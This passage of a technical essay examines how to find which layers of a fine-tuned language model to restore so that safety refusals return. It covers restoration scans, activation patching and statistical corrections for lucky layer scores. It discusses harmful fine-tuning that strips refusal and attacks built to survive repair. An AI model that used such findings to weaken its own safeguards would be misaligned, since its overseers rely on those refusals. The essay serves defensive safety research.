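An improved score after changing one layer is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, scanned models that take both images and text by setting the attention weights of one layer at a time to zero. This deletes all of the layer's attention, whereas zeroing a LoRA matrix deletes only what fine-tuning added. Even so, on 54.1% of the tasks in one benchmark, deleting attention in one of the layers raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Next, a 32-layer model, by more than 5%. Some of those gains are probably luck, because the best of 32 tries will often score well by chance on a small task. Zeroing an MLP usually ruined the output. Restoring an MLP is less disruptive because it replaces one working MLP with another.

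Restoring a layer also makes the model less fine-tuned overall, and that alone may bring back some refusal. The control for this is to shrink the update in every layer by the same factor, c, so that the weights move exactly as far as they do in the restoration:

c = 1 − ‖ΔWₖ‖ / ‖ΔW‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the norm of the whole update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ‖ΔWₖ‖ is the norm of the part in layer k. With a LoRA adapter, one multiplies α by c and changes nothing else. If all 32 layers had updates of equal norm, the ratio ‖ΔWₖ‖/‖ΔW‖ would be 1/√32, or about 0.18, and c would be about 0.82.

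"The same norm" can also mean that the remaining update has the same size in both cases, which gives c = √(1 − ‖ΔWₖ‖² / ‖ΔW‖²). With 32 equal layers, c is 0.98, which barely changes the model and is easy to beat. Matching the distance moved is the harder test, and researchers should state which version they used.

If shrinking the whole update recovers as much refusal as restoring layer k, and loses no more of the new skill, there is no reason to think layer k is special. Lee and colleagues compared a SafeLoRA-style repair with norm-matched shrinking. The repair worked better on models damaged by ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but shrinking worked just as well on models from two attacks designed to survive repair.

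### A constructed scan of 32 layers

The numbers below are invented because there is no published refusal scan to quote. They extend the hypothetical model from the discussion of recovery fractions. The updates to layers 12 and 20 each have a norm equal to 20% of the whole update's norm, so one shrinking control with c = 0.8 works for both.

| Restored | Refusal | Recovery fraction | Task accuracy | Refusal in the reverse scan | Damage fraction |
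|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 0 | 80% | | |
| Layer 12 | 91% | 0.90 | 68% | 93% | 0.05 |
| Layer 14 | 57% | 0.05 | 80% | 67% | 0.70 |
| Layer 20 | 79% | 0.60 | 79% | 77% | 0.45 |
| Any one of the other 29 | 53–59% | −0.05 to 0.10 | 78–81% | 93–97% | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Whole update × 0.8 | 63% | 0.20 | 78% | | |
| Everything | 95% | 1 | 60% | | |

Restoring layer 12 or layer 20 recovers far more refusal than shrinking the whole update, so the location of the change matters as well as its size. In the reverse scan, layer 12's update alone barely reduces refusal, which suggests that the other layers' updates reduce it partly through layer 12. The new skill also depends on layer 12's update, since restoring the layer lowers task accuracy by 12 points. Layer 20 is more typical, with moderate effects on refusal in both scans and almost no loss of task accuracy when restored.

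A forward scan would miss layer 14. Its update alone can cause most of the damage, but the other layers' updates are enough to keep refusal low without it. Layer 14 might still be worth restoring along with other layers, though only the reverse scan gives a reason to try it.

### Layers or single matrices

The same loop works for individual weight matrices. Scanning all 224 matrices of a 32-layer model one by one shows whether an effect comes from attention or the MLP.

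Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, scanned a LoRA both by layer and by individual matrix. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model, using rank-1 adapters on seven matrices in each of its 64 layers, 448 in total. This achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. They then zeroed each adapter in turn, and also all seven in each layer together, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those with every adapter in place. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. The MLP adapters had much larger effects than the attention adapters, and those on the gate matrices had the largest average effect.

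Their measure, KL divergence, is never negative and shows how much the output changes, but not in what way. A layer whose removal brings back refusal could get the same score as one whose removal scrambles the text. KL divergence is a reasonable way to find which parts of an adapter affect the output, but a refusal scan must also identify what effect they have.

Ward and colleagues also removed all the MLP adapters at once while keeping the attention adapters, and the model did worse than the original Qwen model on one of the three benchmarks. A partly restored model can therefore be worse than both checkpoints, which is another reason to measure coherence and task accuracy at every step.

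Effects are harder to detect when scanning single matrices than when scanning whole layers. If the invented model's 40-point loss of refusal were spread evenly and the effects added up, each layer would account for 1.25 points and each matrix for 0.18, which is less than the 0.5 points that one answer contributes in a test of 200 prompts. A scan of single matrices can therefore find something only if a few of them account for most of the loss. Testing 224 matrices instead of 32 layers also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance.

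Attention compares the outputs of the query and key matrices, so restoring only one of them pairs its old weights with new ones that were trained to match the fine-tuned version. It probably makes sense to scan whole layers first and then test individual matrices in the best two or three, treating query and key as one unit.

### What a scan costs

Generating answers takes almost all of the time. Suppose each measurement uses 200 harmful prompts, the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and 300 questions from the fine-tuned task, for 750 answers in total. A forward scan measures each of 32 layers, both checkpoints, the repeat at the end, the restoration of everything and one shrinking control, which makes 37 measurements and 27,750 answers. The reverse scan adds another 24,000 answers. Scanning 224 matrices instead of 32 layers takes 171,750 answers for the forward direction alone. At ten answers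 per second, the forward layer scan would take about 46 minutes and the forward matrix scan nearly five hours, not counting any scoring by a judge model.

Screening reduces this work considerably. Testing every layer on just the 200 harmful prompts takes 6,400 answers, and only the top-scoring layers then need the full set of measurements. The screening answers can also be short if the scorer only looks for a refusal phrase near the beginning. Liu and colleagues similarly chose a layer using 10 to 20 examples, then tested it on examples they hadn't used to choose it. The second step needs new prompts because the top layer's screening score tends to overstate its effect.

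You can also screen layers without generating any text. Bersia and Gaintseva could work with 20 examples per condition partly because they recorded a probability, which carries more information than a yes or no. For refusal, the equivalent would be the probability that the model gives to a fixed opening such as "I can't help with that". Measuring this takes one forward pass per prompt, but the probability can rise a long way without changing what the model writes.

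*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) scores layers before any adapter is trained. It zeroes the attention output and then the MLP output of each layer in the original model, and records how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes, averaged over about 30 inputs. Across five adapter configurations, these scores correlated with the trained adapters' contributions at 0.630 to 0.893. The scores don't distinguish rises in probability from falls, and they don't measure refusal, so they could at most be used to choose which layers to scan first when the scan may have to stop early.

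## Why different tests point to different layers

A scan is needed because earlier research hasn't established which layer to restore, and several groups have located safety in different layers. For Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the published locations include layers 6 to 12, a depth of about 15, and the final layer. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests change different parts of the setup and so measure different things.

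| Test | What it changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight restoration | One layer's weights, from fine-tuned back to aligned | How much refusal returns without this layer's update? |
| Activation patching | A layer's output while the model runs | Can the layers above still produce a refusal from the aligned model's state? |
| Scaling | A layer's weights, which become slightly larger or smaller | Does more influence for this layer mean more refusals? |
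| Comparing internal states | Nothing | At what depth do harmful and harmless prompts produce different states? |

Only weight restoration directly tests whether the repair works. Restoring a layer helps if refusal depends on that layer and fine-tuning has damaged it. Researchers often run the scaling and comparison tests only on the aligned checkpoint, before fine-tuning. Those tests can show that a layer matters for refusal, but not whether fine-tuning has damaged it.

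### Safety layers in the middle of the model

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, combined a comparison of states with scaling. They put every prompt into the same template, which ends with the same token whatever the request. At the embedding, the vector for that last token is identical for harmful and harmless requests. Attention then brings in information from the request, and the vectors move apart. For each layer, Li and colleagues calculated

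angle gap = average of [angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless)]

over 500 random draws from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. In all four aligned models they studied, the gap was almost zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off.

The researchers took the layers where the gap widened as a rough range, then used scaling to find its exact ends. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming prompts the model refused. They counted these mistaken refusals because the model answered too few harmful prompts for that count to separate one range from another. For example, scaling either layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful prompts it answered from 29 to 9.

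Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, refused 169 of the 721 prompts without scaling and 187 with layers 9 to 12 scaled by 1.15. Extending the range up to layer 14 raised the count to 237, and going further lowered it. With the top fixed at 14, extending the range down to layer 6 raised the count to 297, but adding layer 5 cut it to 189. By this method, the safety layers are 6 to 14 in this model, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. All three models have 32 layers.

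Li and colleagues found no angle gap in the pretrained versions of three of their models and concluded that alignment training creates the safety layers. This conclusion seems too strong, because Lee and colleagues used a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models almost as well as in aligned ones. A probe can detect a difference that is too small, relative to the rest of the vector, to show up in an average angle.

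Different methods can also identify different layers in the same model. In concurrent work, Zhao and colleagues pruned layers to find those whose removal harmed safety most. Li and colleagues report that the layers this method identified in Llama-2-chat were entirely different from the ones they had found themselves.

A comparison of states can account for fine-tuning if it uses the checkpoints from before and after. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, which roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled. For each layer, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the states on harmful prompts and divided that by the movement on harmless ones. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 of the 36-layer model, where it reached 2.27, and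 in layers 15 to 19 of the 28-layer model, where it was between 1.25 and 1.50. In the last seven layers of the 28-layer model, it was below 1, which means the states moved more on harmless prompts.

These peaks are in later layers than most of the ranges that Li and colleagues found, but they don't necessarily show where the damage began. Each layer's state depends on every layer before it, so updates to much earlier layers could cause a large shift at layer 23.

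### Why strengthening a layer can lower refusal

In their work on SLDR, Zhang and colleagues scale one layer at a time, both up and down. They use the aligned checkpoint and count refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "kill time". The score for layer l is

κₗ = max over α of [refusals at (1 + α) × weights − refusals at (1 − α) × weights] / α

where α is 0.1 or 0.2. A positive score means that strengthening the layer makes refusals more common. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most layers scored close to zero, but layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12, right next to it, scored −185. Dividing by α makes these numbers look large. The −185 must come from α = 0.2 and a difference of 37 refusals, because α = 0.1 would require 18.5.

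Strengthening part of a safety-trained model can make it refuse less, and one likely reason is dilution. Later modules rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If a layer's output mostly encodes the topic or grammar of the request, making that output larger leaves a smaller share for the refusal signal that other layers have added. Li and colleagues explain the drops in their own counts similarly.

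The choice of prompts may be another reason the tests disagree. A model should answer a question about killing time, so strengthening a layer that helps it recognise the harmless meaning will reduce refusals. That layer would get a negative score because it helps the model understand the prompt correctly. Scores on harmful prompts would help to separate these explanations, since a layer that only helps the model recognise harmless meanings should have little effect on them.

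The formula also treats positive and negative effects differently because it takes the signed maximum over the two values of α. If both results are negative, it keeps the one closer to zero. If one is positive and the other negative, the layer counts as positive.

Zhang and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring layer as the one most prone to corruption by malicious fine-tuning, but the probe can't show this because it runs before any fine-tuning. Their repair, a small adapter trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, also depends little on which layers are chosen. With those two layers, the rate of harmful answers was 0.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1% on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.9% and 0.2% with all the other layers instead.

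Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking with three others on the same Llama model. One comes from *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a defence that looks for the small change in weights that most increases the model's loss on harmful answers. The change follows the gradient of that loss, so it is largest in the layers where the gradient is largest.

| What the score measures | Five highest-ranked layers |
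|---|---|
| Change in refusals under scaling (SLDR) | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| Size of the weight change that most increases harmful loss (Panacea) | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| Gradient of the loss on harmful data with respect to internal states (Targeted Vaccine) | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
| Behaviour of attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of meaning (Surgery) | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

SLDR's ten highest-ranked layers include four of Panacea's top ten, four of Targeted Vaccine's and two of Surgery's. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three on average, so this overlap is hardly better than chance. At least some of these scores must be poor predictors of which layer to restore, and nobody has checked any of them against a restoration scan.

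### Full-state patching and the transition depth

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find the depth from which a damaged model can still refuse. They ran both the aligned and fine-tuned checkpoints on the same tokens. At a chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's whole state with the aligned model's, at every prompt position and for each new token of the answer. They define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reaches half its maximum.

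In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusal rose sharply as the patch moved from layer 12 to layer 15. Patching after layer 12 gave refusal rates of 0% to 5%, patching after layer 15 gave 77% to 91%, and patching close to the end gave 92% to 96%. When Lee and colleagues instead patched in the aligned model's state for a harmless prompt, refusal stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the content of the state.

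The depth of the transition depends on both the model and the fine-tuning run. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the transition came on average near the middle of OLMo-2-13B (about layer 21 of 40), but later in Qwen2.5-14B (about layer 31 of 48) and Yi-1.5-9B (about layer 39 of 48). It also moved with the amount of damage. In separate runs on Llama-3.1-8B, it was at layer 12 after five harmful examples and at layer 17 on average after 100.

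This test is closely related to weight restoration, but it corresponds to restoring a block of layers rather than one layer alone. The patch covers every position and every step, so the layers above it receive the same input as if all the layers below had their aligned weights. Patching after layer 15 should therefore produce the same answers as restoring layers 0 to 15 together, provided the embedding also matches, which it does here because the LoRA adapters don't change it. On this reading, recovering most of Llama's refusal took 16 restored layers, half the model. The jump between layers 12 and 15 shows that layers 13 to 15 make a large difference once layers 0 to 12 are restored, but not what they would do if the layers below them were still damaged.

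A full state also contains much more than a refusal signal. When Lee and colleagues restored only the aligned model's refusal direction in the damaged layers, Llama-3.1-8B recovered little of its refusal behavior.

### Why patching the final layer proves little

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning mainly disrupts the network's final layers. Their evidence is a patching experiment and a measure of how sensitive the weights are.

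The sensitivity measure starts with a gradient, g, which describes how the log probability of a refusal changes as the weights of one matrix move. Averaging over 100 harmful prompts gives a Fisher matrix:

F = average of g · gᵀ

Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, is high if a small change to the weights in some direction would strongly affect the probability of refusing. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 harmless examples and compared the sharpness before and after. In the down projection of the final layer's MLP, it rose 11.2-fold. It rose only 1.2-fold when they measured it for correct answers to science questions instead of refusals. In the middle layers, the sharpness for refusals fell.

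The 11.2-fold rise may have happened partly because the model lost refusals. The gradient of a log probability tends to be small when the model gives the answer a probability near 1, and to grow as that probability falls. Fine-tuning made refusals much less probable and did less harm to science answers, so a larger rise is expected for refusals. This doesn't explain why the rise was confined to the last layers. Sharpness also measures what a further change to the weights could do, whereas a restoration scan is meant to find what the existing update has done.

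In the patching experiment, Guo and colleagues compared the model's scores for possible first words of its answer. They defined the margin as the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliance word. They copied the aligned model's state into the fine-tuned model at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time, and calculated the share of the lost margin that came back, as with a recovery fraction. This share grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

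However, a patch at that point is bound to restore nearly everything, because only a last normalisation and the unembedding remain after the final layer before the model picks a word. If fine-tuning hadn't changed those two parts, the patch would have restored exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. The missing 3.1% presumably reflects small changes to them. Lee and colleagues also patch at the last layer, but they use the result only as a maximum for comparing other layers.

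A toy model with three layers shows the difference between patching and restoring. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1 for a harmful prompt, and the model refuses if the final number is at least 5. The aligned layers multiply it by 2, 2 and 1.5. After fine-tuning, they multiply it by 1.5, 1 and 1.4.

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Share recovered | Refuses? |
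|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 | No |
| Patch after layer 1 | 1.5 → 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.18 | No |
| Patch after layer 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 → 4 | 5.6 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Patch after layer 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 → 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Restore layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.18 | No |
| Restore layer 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.2 | 0.54 | No |
| Restore layer 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.04 | No |

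An arrow marks the point where a patch replaces the fine-tuned value with the aligned one.

Patching after layer 3 recovers everything because it supplies the output of three clean layers. Restoring layer 3's weights recovers only 4%, because the layer still receives 1.5 from the damaged layers below, and multiplying that by 1.5 instead of 1.4 makes little difference. Patching after layer 1 and restoring layer 1 give the same result because there are no layers below it to repair.

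The toy model also has a sharp transition at layer 2, but restoring layer 2 alone doesn't bring back refusal. The patch at layer 2 also includes the repair of layer 1. A real model could likewise have a clear transition depth but no single layer that brings back refusal when restored.

Guo and colleagues' patching results rise more gradually with depth than Lee and colleagues' results, even though both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues patched only one position. After a patch in the middle of the network, attention in later layers can still bring in damaged information from the rest of the prompt. The two groups also used different training data and measured different outcomes.

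Li and colleagues copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers, including the last, into the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The resulting model answered questions more sensibly but still didn't refuse harmful ones. This suggests that aligned weights at the end of a network aren't enough for refusal by themselves, although the test is harder than restoration because the lower layers of a pretrained model have never had alignment training.

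### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge gives another reason for caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, an older 28-layer model. To locate a fact such as that Paris is in France, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embedding of "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the right answer, copied clean MLP states back into five adjacent layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability this restored. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the down projection of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer.

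Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, since edits at a given layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Results were much the same with other editing methods and models.

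Tracing shows which states carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The two can point to different layers because editing a layer may override a fact that the layer doesn't store.

This warning applies to refusal, but the numbers don't carry over directly. ROME can write something new into a layer, and on average it achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. Restoration can only remove an update, so it does nothing to a layer that fine-tuning left unchanged. The choice of layer therefore probably matters more for restoration than for ROME.

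Hase and colleagues also compared facts one by one, whereas a refusal scan averages over many prompts. ROME's developers chose layer 6 using causal tracing results averaged over facts, and edits there work very well. An average location might therefore be more useful for refusal than one would expect from a correlation of −0.13. But ROME worked at almost every layer, so it would have been hard to pick a bad one.

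Lee and colleagues cite this research as a reason to test whether a located region is also a good place to intervene. When they froze the layers up to the transition depth, training on 100 harmful examples still removed refusal.

Hase and colleagues found a partial exception in a task they call Fact Forcing, where the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite a noisy input, as causal tracing does. In this task, tracing results were related to how well the edits worked, but the choice of layer predicted this much better. For refusal, this suggests trusting a test more when its intervention resembles the planned repair. Full-state patching closely matches restoring every layer up to a certain depth. The single-layer scan matches restoring one layer and leaving the rest fine-tuned.

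## Testing whether the best layer in a scan is real

A single-layer scan measures the right thing, but choosing the layer with the highest score is risky. Every score is partly due to chance, and a layer with a lucky score is more likely to rank first, so the top score tends to overstate that layer's effect. This selection bias, also known as the winner's curse, can make a layer look promising even when no layer has any effect.

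### How much luck adds to the best score

Even if restoring a layer has no real effect on refusal, it slightly changes the weights, which changes some borderline answers. Suppose each restoration changes 8 answers out of 100, and each change is equally likely to add or remove a refusal. The net change in refusals then averages zero, with a standard error of √8, or about 2.8 answers, which is 2.8 percentage points.

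A single layer tested on its own would therefore usually score within 3 points of zero. But the highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 32 layers will seem to raise refusal by about 5.9 points. In a scan of 224 matrices, the best lies 2.78 standard errors above the mean, or about 7.9 points. More prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it:

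| Prompts in the scan | Standard error | Apparent gain, best of 32 layers | Apparent gain, best of 224 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 points | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |

If fine-tuning had lowered the model's refusal rate by 20 points, a chance gain of 5.9 points would look like a recovery fraction of almost 0.3. In the constructed scan of 32 layers, restoring layer 12 added 36 points and restoring layer 20 added 24, both too large to be explained by chance on this scale. The best of the other 30 layers added 4 points, about what chance would produce with 200 prompts.

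Repeating the scan at temperature zero can't show whether the best layer scored highest by luck, because the model gives the same answers to the same prompts. That luck comes from which borderline prompts happened to be in the test set.

These figures assume that the changes are normally distributed and independent between layers. Assuming a normal distribution introduces little error here. If each restoration changes exactly eight answers, no restoration can gain more than 8 points, and averaging over the possible outcomes gives an expected best gain of 5.6 points for 32 layers and 7.2 for 224 matrices.

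Independence is less realistic, because every restored model answers the same prompts and the scan compares them all with the same fine-tuned checkpoint. If that checkpoint happened to answer a few borderline prompts that it would usually refuse, every layer will look better. If the changes for any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the average best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the 5.9 points to 4.1. The shared luck averages zero over many prompt sets, but in any one scan it can shift all 32 scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 2 points in this example.

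### The general formula

In practice, some layers probably do have real effects. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when true effects vary too. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best, but the statistics are the same for layers. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

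overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · m + average of c

where:

- s is the standard deviation of the layers' true effects
- e is the standard deviation of the luck specific to each layer
- σ = √(s² + e²) is the resulting spread of the measured effects
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of that variation that is real
- m is the average highest of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32 and 2.78 for 224
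- c is the error that all candidates share

If no layer has an effect, s and h² are zero and the formula gives the same 5.9 points as before. The next table still assumes 100 prompts and 32 independent layers but lets the true effects vary. Leads are in points above the average layer.

| Spread of true effects (s) | Best layer's measured lead | Its true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
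| 5 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 1.6 |

The more the layers really differ, the less the winning score owes to luck.

The average of c is zero only if the choice of prompts didn't depend on the fine-tuned model's answers. A scan might include only the prompts that the model failed to refuse, since those need repair. Every changed answer then adds a refusal, because there are none to remove. In the example with no real effects, such a scan would make all 32 layers appear to gain 8 points.

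Hu and Tang tested the formula by choosing the best of four rewrites on part of a 600-question set and measuring that rewrite on the rest. When they chose using 16 questions, the best rewrite kept only 1% to 51% of its lead over the average rewrite. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and various numbers of questions. This is a fairly easy test, because the formula's inputs came from the same data.

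A harder check used inputs from a separate pilot and only the first rewrite that each run accepted, before any question had been reused. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. In individual settings, the model was off by several points. On one task, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 12.9.

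Assuming that effects are normally distributed also causes some of the error. When a few candidates had extreme effects, the formula overestimated how much of a lead would remain, and using the actual distribution of effects nearly halved the average error. Layer effects may well follow this pattern, with most close to zero and one or two large, so the formula is better for estimating the rough size of the problem than for correcting a particular score.

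Reporting only results that pass a threshold can cause a similar bias, even with only one candidate. Suppose restoring a layer truly lowers refusal by one standard error, and researchers report the result only if refusal seems to rise. By Hu and Tang's calculation, the reported results will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, or 4.3 points with 100 prompts.

### Confirming the choice on new prompts

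The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its effect on another. With 400 new prompts, and 8% of answers still changing at random, the standard error is about 1.4 points. A layer that scored best on the first set only by luck has an expected gain of zero on the new prompts, and its measured gain will fall within 2.8 points of zero about 95% of the time. A layer that really adds 4 points will show a gain above 2.8 points about 80% of the time.

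Confirmation takes fewer answers than choosing the layer because only one layer needs to be tested. The restored model and the fine-tuned checkpoint each answer the 400 prompts, for 800 answers in total, whereas choosing among 32 layers on 100 prompts takes 3,200. AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough for both steps. Choosing on AdvBench and confirming on HarmBench would also test whether the repair carries over to a different kind of request.

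Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report a scan result that failed follow-up tests. To find where a model processes a misleading hint from a supposed professor, they patched six layers at each of 24 token positions. They looked for a site where patching undid the hint's effect more in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in matched controls. The scan found one, but patching the most promising sites together gave a negative difference, and so did a test on cases not used to choose the sites. They warn against reading much into the negative sign because of how they scaled the measure, but neither test reproduced the positive result.

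The new prompts must differ in content from those used in the scan. Hu and Tang separated their question sets by identification number but later found 12 questions with identical wording in both. Removing them did not change the main conclusions. Overlap is harder to find among harmful prompts, because an exact-match search would miss two requests for the same bomb recipe that are worded differently.

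A confirmation set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the first layer fails and someone tries the second and then the third on the same 400 prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection. Reporting the best of three finalists causes the same bias on a smaller scale, adding about 1.2 points if none of the three has a real effect. Hu and Tang found that after 11 to 20 rounds of rewriting, scores on a reused set of 16 questions were too high by 13.6 points on average. With 256 questions, the excess was 1.7 points.

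Confirmation keeps selection from inflating the reported gain, but it doesn't improve the choice. In the same experiments, a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half did no better over whole runs than accepting the best score. Splitting a small set leaves too few questions for either choosing or confirming. With 16 questions in total, the rule ended 1.6 points lower on average, though the standard error was 1.2.

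The confirmation set also needs to be reasonably large. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 5.7 points, which is as large as a typical gain. Detecting differences of a few points would have required a few hundred questions.

### Paired tests and corrections for many layers

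McNemar's test is the natural significance test for the confirmation set because both models answered the same prompts. It ignores every prompt on which they agree. If the restoration has no effect, each remaining prompt is as likely to be a gained refusal as a lost one. Suppose 32 of the 400 answers change, 24 to a refusal and 8 away from one. The net gain is 16 refusals, or 4 percentage points. If the restoration had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

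Treating the two refusal rates as if they came from separate groups of prompts would discard most of this information. A rise from 55% to 59% on 400 prompts would then have a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 1.4, and the rise would look like noise.

McNemar's test assumes that the researcher chose the layer in advance. Hu and Tang point out that the test's guarantee on the false-positive rate no longer holds if the researcher picks the best candidate and then tests it on the same items. In the example with no real effects, a layer looks significant if at least seven of its eight changed answers become refusals, because the one-sided p-value is then 0.035 or less. With 32 independent layers, at least one will reach that threshold by chance in 68% of scans.

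The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of layers. For 32 layers, a p-value has to be below 0.0016. If only eight answers change, no layer can pass, because the one-sided p-value is 0.0039 even when all eight become refusals. To pass, a layer needs at least ten changed answers, all in the same direction, and a matrix in a scan of 224 needs at least 13. A scan with few prompts can therefore help choose a layer to test further, even if it can't show by itself that the layer's effect is real.

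Holm's correction, which Hu and Tang used for their planned tests, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next smallest with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For both corrections, the number of comparisons must include everything that was tried, so someone who scanned 32 layers with two refusal scorers and kept the better result made 64 comparisons.

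Strict tests on small samples also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if it passed McNemar's test on 16 questions. Two of the models they tested ended up 7.4 and 12.3 points worse at classifying questions than when Hu and Tang accepted the best-scoring rewrite. So a layer that fails a corrected test on 100 prompts may still be worth restoring.

### A null distribution for the best score

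Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the layers are related, but they are stricter than necessary when the scores rise and fall together. A better match is to work out how high the best score would be if no layer had an effect, while keeping the correlations found in the scan. Using the saved answers, the procedure is:

1. For each prompt and layer, record +1 for a gained refusal, −1 for a lost one and 0 for no change.
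2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, reverse the signs for that prompt in all 32 layers at once.
3. Calculate each layer's average change and note the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

The corrected p-value is the share of these repeats in which the highest average is at least as high as the real scan's. Reversing a prompt's signs in all layers at once preserves the tendency of some prompts to change in many layers. The procedure needs no new answers from the model and takes seconds.

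The test assumes that, without a real effect, gained and lost refusals are equally likely. This assumption fails for prompts chosen because the fine-tuned checkpoint answered them. In the independent example, the best layer gains at least 4 points in 99% of scans, at least 6 in 68% and the full 8 in 12%, so even a gain of 8 would have a corrected p-value of 0.12.

A low p-value here means only that at least one restoration has an effect. For the layer to be special, restoring it must also recover more refusal than shrinking the whole update by the same distance.

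### Shrinking the scores toward the average

If the scan is the only data available, one can at least correct the best score for the luck it probably contains. The corrected estimate is

average layer + h² × (measured effect − average layer)

where h² is again the share of the variation that is real. Suppose the measured effects of the 32 layers have a variance of 16 and luck accounts for 8 of it. Then h² is 0.5. If the average layer gains 1 point and the best gains 9, the best estimate for that layer is 1 + 0.5 × 8, or 5 points.

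Only the noise specific to each layer needs to be subtracted from the spread in scores, because noise shared by all layers moves every score together and doesn't widen the spread. This layer-specific part can be estimated by comparing restored models with one another instead of with the fine-tuned checkpoint. In Hu and Tang's experiments, it was about 44% to 60% of the total noise variance. Subtracting the total, as they did in their pilot, makes the real differences between layers look too small.

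Shrinkage worked well on average. With 16 questions, the best rewrites' unadjusted leads were 5.0 points too high, while the shrunken leads came within 0.6 points of the held-out results. But a single run gave an imprecise estimate of h². Shrinkage also can't remove luck that all candidates share, and it left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in the average gains reported for individual settings. It applies the same factor to every layer, so it never changes which layer ranks first. Where new prompts are available, testing on them is a better use of effort.

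### More prompts cannot replace more fine-tuning runs

All of these remedies address chance in which prompts were tested. That is enough for someone repairing one damaged model, since only that model's answers matter. A claim such as "restoring layer 20 repairs Llama-3.1-8B after harmless fine-tuning" is about models that don't exist yet, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can end with different weights because the random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. Fraser and colleagues found that the amount of damage can also differ between runs, and it might be spread differently across layers. Testing one of these models on 10,000 prompts therefore gives a very precise estimate of what restoring layer 20 does to that model, but very little evidence about what it would do to a model from another run.

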